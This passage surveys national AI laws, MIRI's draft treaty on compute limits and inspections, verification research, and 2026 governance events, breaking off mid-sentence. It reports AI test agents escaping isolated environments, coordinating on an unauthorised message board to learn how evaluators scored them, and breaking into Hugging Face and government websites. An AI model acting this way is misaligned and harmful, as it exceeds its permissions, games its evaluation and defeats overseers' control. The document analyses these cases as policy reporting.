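California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication and reporting. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Covering internal use is unusual, because most of the other laws concentrate on models that the public can use.

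A large developer that breaks its own framework violates California's SB 53, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives some legal force to promises like those in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies still write their own frameworks, though, and may weaken them if they publish the change and their reasons.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody might therefore go unreported.

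New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and the final law does not include the ban.

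### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of systems above a threshold, set by decree at 10²⁶ operations, to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand documents, send officials into a company's offices when it suspects a violation, and order the company to correct or stop the violation. On paper, these powers go further than California's. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

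Under China's 2023 rules, a company that offers generative AI able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The written deadline for the filing is ten working days after launch, but in practice companies need the regulator's approval of the model before they offer it to the public. Officials can also require a company to explain its training data and algorithm, and they can suspend a service.

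The Chinese assessments were designed mainly to control content. The national standard lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of output such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could pass an assessment of all 31 and still be good at attacking computer networks. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the kind of internal use that is in dispute in Europe.

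### Britain and Washington

Britain has no law that requires a frontier developer to report a model's abilities or hand the model over for testing. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can demand information and inspect premises, but only to check how an organisation handles personal data.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, as are the commitments that companies made to the White House in September 2026.

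A Senate bill would change this, but Congress has not passed it. On 24 September 2026, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

| Place | What developers must report | To whom | How soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models above 10²⁵ operations; serious incidents | AI Office | Two weeks for a new model; "without undue delay" for incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
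| California | Critical incidents; risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; urgent dangers to a suitable authority, such as the police | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger; internal risks normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | Results of risk management above 10²⁶ operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | No fixed deadline for incidents in the Act | 30 million won |
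| China | Security assessment; details of the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | Algorithm within ten working days of launch; approval before launch in practice | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | No one | None | None |
| US federal government | Nothing specific to frontier models | No one | None | None |

### A developer that refuses access

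Suppose an American company with a turnover of €20 billion trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. The company plans to sell it worldwide and refuses to let any government test it first.

In Brussels, the case could go like this:

1. The AI Office asks for the company's own test results and finds them inadequate.
2. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and sets a deadline.
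3. The company misses the deadline. If the danger is urgent and the company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can provisionally bar the model from the European market.
4. The Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings and gives the company at least 21 days to answer.
5. It imposes a fine of up to €600 million, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

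The Commission would still not have seen the model. It could make refusal very expensive, but the company might give up its European customers and sell elsewhere. Europeans could not then buy the model, but they would still be exposed to attacks by people who used it in other countries.

California could not order the company to admit a tester. It could sue if the company broke a promise in its framework to allow outside testing, or lied about the danger, but a $1 million penalty is only 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover. New York will have similar powers from January. South Korea's ministry could investigate a suspected breach of its safety rules and order the company to correct it, but the fine for ignoring the order would be trivial. China's regulator could keep the model out of public services in China. AISI and CAISI could only ask again or warn the public about the refusal.

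Most of these options would be more limited if the company kept the model for its own researchers. The Commission would have to show that the research exemption did not apply, and China's 2023 rules would not cover the model. California would still be entitled to the company's own summary of the risks from internal use.

These laws are even harder to apply to a government that builds the model itself. The EU's Act excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes, and the other laws cover what companies do within one country or state. The Commission can demand the weights of a Chinese model that a company sells in Europe, but it has no right to enter a Chinese military laboratory, and China has no right to enter an American one. Unlike the NPT, none of these AI laws requires a state to admit foreign inspectors.

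## 2024 to 2026: designs for an agency with inspectors

The most detailed plan for letting foreign inspectors into data centres comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* noted that few people had tried to draft a concrete proposal. Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with fifteen articles and notes on earlier treaties that did similar things. They think superintelligence built with current methods could well cause human extinction, so their treaty would halt its development, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

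### A coalition of two

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead because most frontier development happens there. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later admit other countries. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections, test models and update the technical rules. Its Director-General could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

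The draft sets three limits on training compute:

- Above 10²² operations, a training run needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²³ operations, nobody may do further training on an existing model.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model.

The highest limit matches the one proposed for MAGIC in 2023. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. Under the proposal, companies could keep running those models but not train successors on the same scale, although the Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

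Inspectors have to find the chips to enforce the limits. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, without declaring them. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Larger clusters would have to be in declared and monitored facilities. The table gives the draft's estimates of how quickly a cluster could reach the lowest and highest limits, and how soon governments could register it. The estimates are based on about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, two and a half times the speed in the earlier example, because they are for less precise arithmetic.

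| Chips (H100s) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find, list and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but on these estimates some of the smallest clusters would stay unregistered into the second year. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes secret data centres as hard to detect, and recommends tracking the chips themselves.

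The Technical Body would therefore follow new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any. In 2012 Branwen had suggested regulating such factories to slow the whole chip industry, but this draft would let most of it continue.

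### One data centre under the treaty

Suppose an American company owns a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Under the draft, its dealings with the Technical Body would go roughly like this:

1. On the first day the company reports the site, and American and foreign inspectors arrive to make sure that nobody removes any chips. The company still owns them and can leave them where they are.
2. Within 120 days the American government files a register of the chips, with their types, serial numbers and connections. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
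3. The company continues to run existing models for its customers. Inspectors watch through cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the jobs the company has declared.
4. The company wants to move 500 chips to another site. The Technical Body must receive 14 days' notice and approve the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction.
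5. The company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²² operations. It must first disclose the code, the training data and the expected number of operations. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list.
6. If a saved version of the model shows worrying abilities, the Technical Body can pause the training.

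Approval would probably take much longer than the run in step 5, which would last less than an hour and a half. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take 28 hours. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium within a month. That would be far too slow here, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the company must switch them off.

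One fairly simple check is for inspectors to allow only slow cables between a company's chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so the company could still serve its customers but could not train on a large scale.

The powers in this example would change what a developer does, which puts them at the top of the five-step scale. Because the draft allows less physical access to military and intelligence sites, the powers may be weaker there, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably choose such a site.

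### Research, surprise inspections and force

Limits on compute would gradually stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If 16 chips are the right limit today, the equivalent three years later would be less than one:

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 chips

The draft restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across many sites. Without these limits, inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. The Technical Body would classify such research as "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "banned", which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

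American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong expected a treaty to require intrusive monitoring of scientists. Chip tracking reduces the need for this monitoring but doesn't eliminate it.

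A member that suspects a secret site could request a "challenge inspection". If the Council approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a related draft. Article III creates a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection. That removes the veto but gives the great powers a reason to stay out, as Wilson's plan for majority voting would have done in 2013.

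Scher and colleagues' draft requires a country accused of a breach to explain itself within five days. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop when the danger has passed, and the other members promise not to retaliate. In 2012 Miller imagined an American president ordering an air strike on a Chinese AI project, and this draft would make such a strike legal between the two countries.

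Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The precedent is uncomfortable because the IAEA still could not inspect the sites more than a year later.

A member could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, rather than the three months the NPT requires. Before leaving, it would have to disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment or place them under the Council's control. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce and point to North Korea's departure from the NPT.

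### MIRI changes its mind

The same institute had once argued against plans of this kind. In 2001 Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign, and in 2010 the institute wrote that the competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. Its new draft contains a regulation specific enough to enforce, which Yudkowsky had asked Hibbard for in 2003. A court would not need to understand the model to decide whether a run used more than 10²⁴ operations.

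The obstacle from 2010 remains. Scher and colleagues write that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they call their text a goal to build towards. They also list its drawbacks: the world would give up useful technology, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over chips and researchers.

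MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or public pressure could change that quickly. It suggests that the two countries could start with smaller steps, first promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, then notifying each other of large training runs, and then testing verification methods together.

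Having a text ready makes sense, but a crisis might lead countries to compete rather than agree. Goertzel and Pitt expected politicians to act only after an "AGI Sputnik", and the original Sputnik led the two superpowers to compete harder.

### What inspectors could check

Whether such a treaty could work also depends on what inspectors can find out about a computation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from Oxford University, examines this question. Scher and Brundage are among its many co-authors, so it is not a fully independent check on their own proposals.

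To keep their conclusions from depending on luck, Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions. Developers can split training among distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Algorithms may improve quickly. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. They then judged how well countries could verify different kinds of agreement:

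| Agreement | If countries started today | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge or chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and handling AI emergencies | No | Perhaps |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

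The joint project that Bostrom preferred in 2014 is the easiest to verify. MIRI's draft belongs in the fourth row, where the answer for today is no. Scher and colleagues still believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, because inspectors could shut down whatever they could not check. This approach is crude but needs little new technology.

Harack and colleagues describe four kinds of methods countries can use to check on each other. They can watch each other with satellites and spies, which requires no permission. They can interview staff, which is quick to arrange but unreliable on its own. They can use security features inside AI chips, or attach separate devices to the network around the chips.

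Adding new features to the chips would take years, and companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to cooperate. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it, so a rival could never be sure what else the chip did. Separate devices are simpler, and older factories can make them while both sides watch. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them within several months.

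Their main scheme tries to prove that a computation followed the rules without showing it to the other country:

1. A device on the network, or a security feature that some chips already have, records the data and code in use. It produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short string that matches only those data but doesn't reveal them.
2. The operator sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
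3. Computers there check that the data match the commitment, so the operator cannot substitute a harmless job.
4. They run the other country's tests on the data, and the tests can also stay secret.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

This resembles the scheme Baker took from Shavit, in which inspectors compare snapshots from chips with a developer's records. The neutral data centre adds a place to make the comparison without either side seeing the other's secrets.

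Much of the inspection system still has to be built. Harack and colleagues list seven areas for research, including whether the chips' existing security can withstand the best state hackers, how to design the network devices, and how to secure a neutral data centre against everyone. They also ask whether armies could put their chips in movable containers, so that inspectors could monitor the chips without learning their location. They think a robust system is possible within a few years if the leading countries make a serious effort.

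An agency would also need people. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined data on 33 arms control treaties. Countries in two-country treaties nearly always inspected each other, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-country treaties did. Such inspectors also relied much more on cameras and other remote monitoring, which would suit data centres. But inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

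### Scattered chips and better algorithms

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considered a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance but could keep developing AI. Even this agreement would face technical problems. A developer could divide a run among several companies or countries. A better algorithm could allow a legal run to produce a model that the limit was supposed to prevent. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by working longer on a problem, without new training.

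The first problem is serious if the Oxford assumption about distant data centres is right. Under MIRI's draft, 1,000 sites with 16 chips each could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours. This would be illegal because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to notice it. The chips would cost about $500 million at 2025 prices, which governments could afford but hobbyists could not.

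To guard against better algorithms, MIRI's draft restricts research on them, allows only approved techniques in monitored runs, and sets its limits low to leave some margin. If algorithms improve anyway, the Technical Body can detect this by testing new models and then lower the limits. The research restrictions may be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and that the agreement could not withstand one that succeeded with little computing power. McGinnis similarly warned in 2010 that a treaty covering the known methods might miss later ones.

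### Secrets that inspections reveal

Daley's main objection concerns spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell a test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. Partly because of that risk, that year's test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

An inspector who checks how a data centre uses its AI chips might learn how a company trains its models or which buildings are used for secret work. Daley argues that AI increases this risk, because better software can extract more from the same records, including records an inspector stored years earlier. If a government fears this, it will reveal less. Its rival will then be less certain that the government is complying, and will ask for more access.

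Joy had already expected companies to resist inspection to protect their secrets. Daley adds that better monitoring tools can make an agreement harder to reach.

The neutral data centre is the best available reply, since it would release only the results. Daley wants a similar property he calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers this unproven against a hostile state, and no device can stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they already know. Governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recommends that both sides test the methods together before they negotiate, as seismologists did for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests.

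### Koonin's bedroom laboratory

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that there can be "No IAEA for AI". Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, writes that nuclear inspections work because inspectors can visit facilities and measure materials. People can copy a model in seconds. From outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips looks just like weather forecasting. Since researchers publish their methods, he thinks people can do AI research in a bedroom.

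This repeats the garage argument of 2010, which is weaker now because nobody can train a frontier model at home and the largest data centres are visible from space. Renting chips doesn't hide the work from the company that owns them, and an inspector inside a data centre could measure the traffic between chips, which satellites can't detect.

Koonin is right about copies. MIRI's draft limits further training on published models but does not recall them. If a published model is already dangerous, counting chips at the largest sites will do little to contain it. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to act before anyone trains such a model.

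Koonin also expects voters to reject any lasting restraint, because it would deprive them of better medicine, harvests and weather forecasts. Shulman and Armstrong raised a similar problem in 2011. MIRI's draft would let people keep existing models and many specialised ones, but they would still lose the benefits of more capable general models.

Koonin instead recommends narrow agreements on subjects he considers easier to verify, such as autonomous weapons and the use of AI to design biological weapons. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret.

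### The advantage of cheating

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign a treaty in order to break it. They say American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese government would let its own companies cheat and catch up. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. In a passage that they say Claude largely wrote, they add that inspectors cannot monitor computing time, model weights or engineering talent. Koonin likewise expects open societies to comply and closed ones to do as they please.

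Their argument about motives has changed little since McGinnis wrote about rogue states, and no technical device answers it. But MIRI's draft doesn't depend on China being honest. American inspectors would have to approve monitored training runs in China, and the United States would receive all the Technical Body's information and could continue to spy.

Smuggling is a stronger objection to the draft. Dodge and Hochberg mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At the speed they assume, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Those chips might escape notice if they were spread across a hundred smaller buildings, though a single site holding all of them would be hard to hide.

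Dodge and Hochberg would prefer the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making equipment and cloud services. This has an advantage over a treaty because it does not need China's consent. But it depends on knowing where the chips go, so smuggling would undermine it too. It would also let the race continue, which is the danger MIRI wants to avoid.

Some countries might also refuse to join. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter them without worldwide membership. That may be true of a small country, but a coalition could hardly treat the United States or China the same way.

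### After inspectors find a breach

Wasil looked at what happens after an inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to any member country and launch a challenge inspection with 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia blocked heavier penalties in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia faced American sanctions, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation when Wasil wrote.

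Wasil draws a different lesson from Iran. The United States negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal and then left it under a new president, so one of the founders of an AI agreement may be the country that breaks it up. Wasil concludes that an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, because countries will not comply forever.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that countries have not used formal challenge inspections against suspects with powerful protectors. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no country has to make an accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but the suspect could still refuse to let inspectors in.

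Brundage supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear materials, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML. He thinks the agency would need access and credibility. The IAEA largely had both in Iran, where few people doubted its main findings, but the country was still bombed. He expects that an AI agency could track the ten largest data centres fairly easily, but that tracking the next hundred or thousand would be much harder. It might also struggle to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research.

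Time may be the greatest difficulty. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take months and others only hours or minutes. In the example of the 10,000-chip data centre, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 116 days, long enough for the accused country to explain itself and for inspectors to arrive. A smaller run of 10²⁴ would finish in 28 hours, before the five days allowed for an explanation had passed.

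## 2026: new commitments and renewed calls for an agency

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI. He suggested that an organisation like the IAEA could coordinate the work, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. OpenAI had first proposed such a body in 2023. In the ten months after the summit, the company backed several international arrangements, while its test agents broke into other organisations' computers. The American government rejected global governance of AI and instead signed a voluntary pact with AI companies.

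### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. China and France were also among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, according to ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026).

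Governments agreed widely partly because they committed to little. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with the principle of "welfare for all" and the hope that everyone will share the benefits of AI. A revised draft from the summit referred to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, described a shift in focus from safety to the adoption of AI, which had already begun in Paris. American officials promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models. Brookings thought the American endorsement meant the government might support voluntary cooperation even while it opposed formal global institutions.

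Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Altman urged quick action partly because data centres might contain more of the world's intellectual capacity by 2028 than exists outside them. He also warned against concentrating the technology in one company or country. That would seem to rule out a single developer like MAGIC, a proposed institution that would be the only one allowed to build the most advanced AI. The coordinating role he described in New Delhi was weaker than that of the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023, which could inspect systems and restrict their release.

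At the same summit, Guterres announced the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). The General Assembly had created the panel the year before, after his advisory body recommended it. The panel assesses evidence for governments, so it belongs on the first step of the five-step scale, which is receiving information.

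### From a US-led body to a UN agency

In May OpenAI supported a more definite plan, for a global body that the United States would lead and China would join. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI. Those tasks reach the third step of the scale, setting standards.

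Including China would fill the largest gap in the existing network of institutes. But it is hard to see why China would accept American leadership of a body that sets standards for Chinese companies, or why an American government that opposes global institutions would want to run one.

In June the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either through misuse or by acting on its own, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. On 6 and 7 July governments held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* quotes Guterres telling them that companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". Every country can take part, including those with neither an AI institute nor a leading developer, but the dialogue is only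 for discussion and cannot give developers orders.

Four days before the Geneva meeting, Altman had called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" under a US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, welcomed the idea but objected that he had left out the United Nations. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had both served on the UN advisory body, which concluded in 2024 that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement.

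They now wanted governments to draw up a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Their argument rests on four problems:

- AI improves faster than governments can pass laws or hire regulators.
- Countries are writing different rules for companies that operate everywhere, and most states cannot regulate frontier AI on their own.
- Companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability.
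- A few countries and companies may take most of the benefits while everyone shares the risks.

The agency would maintain the scientific evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, train regulators, and give governments a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. The network of AI institutes would supply much of the agency's technical knowledge and gain, in Chesterman and Hall's phrase, "a global home".

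Chesterman and Hall would let a coalition of willing states start the agency without a universal treaty, which would avoid years of negotiation. They named Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as possible founders. The United States and China would eventually be indispensable, but the agency could start without them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith similarly expected an informal forum to grow into something stronger.

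However, a coalition without the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, would have little to inspect. It could publish standards and train staff, but it would need a company's consent to test an unreleased model from either country. Its members could gain some leverage by barring untested models from their markets, as the EU can already do under its law. Chesterman and Hall did not include this measure in their outline.

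They also argued that the main conflict is between governments and private companies, and that rivalry between East and West matters less. Events that summer supported the first point, since the intruders were a company's own agents. The second looks weaker, because President Trump cited competition with China when he rejected a slowdown in September.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluators were scoring them.

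METR could explain much of what had happened, but as a non-profit it had no power to make OpenAI change its practices. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) listed several other intrusions that became public in September. OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and the US Commerce Department, which oversees the institute that tests OpenAI's models. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found these intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

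Görgen also cited a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, employees had warned OpenAI's managers that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a similar trade of safety for speed in 2013.

Other companies had similar incidents. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

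California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A legal advocacy group had already sued OpenAI over the same attack under California's anti-hacking law.

A lawsuit gives outsiders some powers that METR lacked. A party can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a court can award money or order a company to change its conduct. But a court acts after the harm, often years later, and rules only on the claims before it. If OpenAI wins or settles, the case may set no rule for other developers.

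### September at the United Nations

The incidents divided the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for slower development. Altman backed a slower pace two days later but said he did not mean a halt, while Trump rejected a broad slowdown because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted to continue at full speed.

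On 17 September, TIME published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, an essay by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü's former organisation is a useful precedent for short-notice inspections, but its experience with Syria shows how much it depends on governments to punish violations.

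On 21 September, before the UN General Assembly met, OpenAI revised its own request and called for a US-led global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). The coalition would develop technical standards, according to *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle.

The same day, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Such a declaration legally binds developers only if a government turns it into law. On 22 September, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to the assembly as Secretary-General, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the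 Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) also reported the appeals to the Council and Trump's statement that the United States "rejects" global governance of AI.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but wanted laws that individual countries could pass at once. Under his plan, companies would need a licence before developing a model and again before releasing it, and would have to guarantee that it was safe and controllable. Executives could face criminal charges for serious harm, and governments would deny market access to companies that broke basic safety rules. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build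 more capable AI. His licences would give governments much more power than the common tests that Altman and Amodei requested. But Yudkowsky's doubt from 2001 applies to the licences, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very advanced system is safe.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so the accord covers the frontier models of 2026 despite its name. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the lunch at the White House, but Microsoft did not sign.

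The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes in detail:

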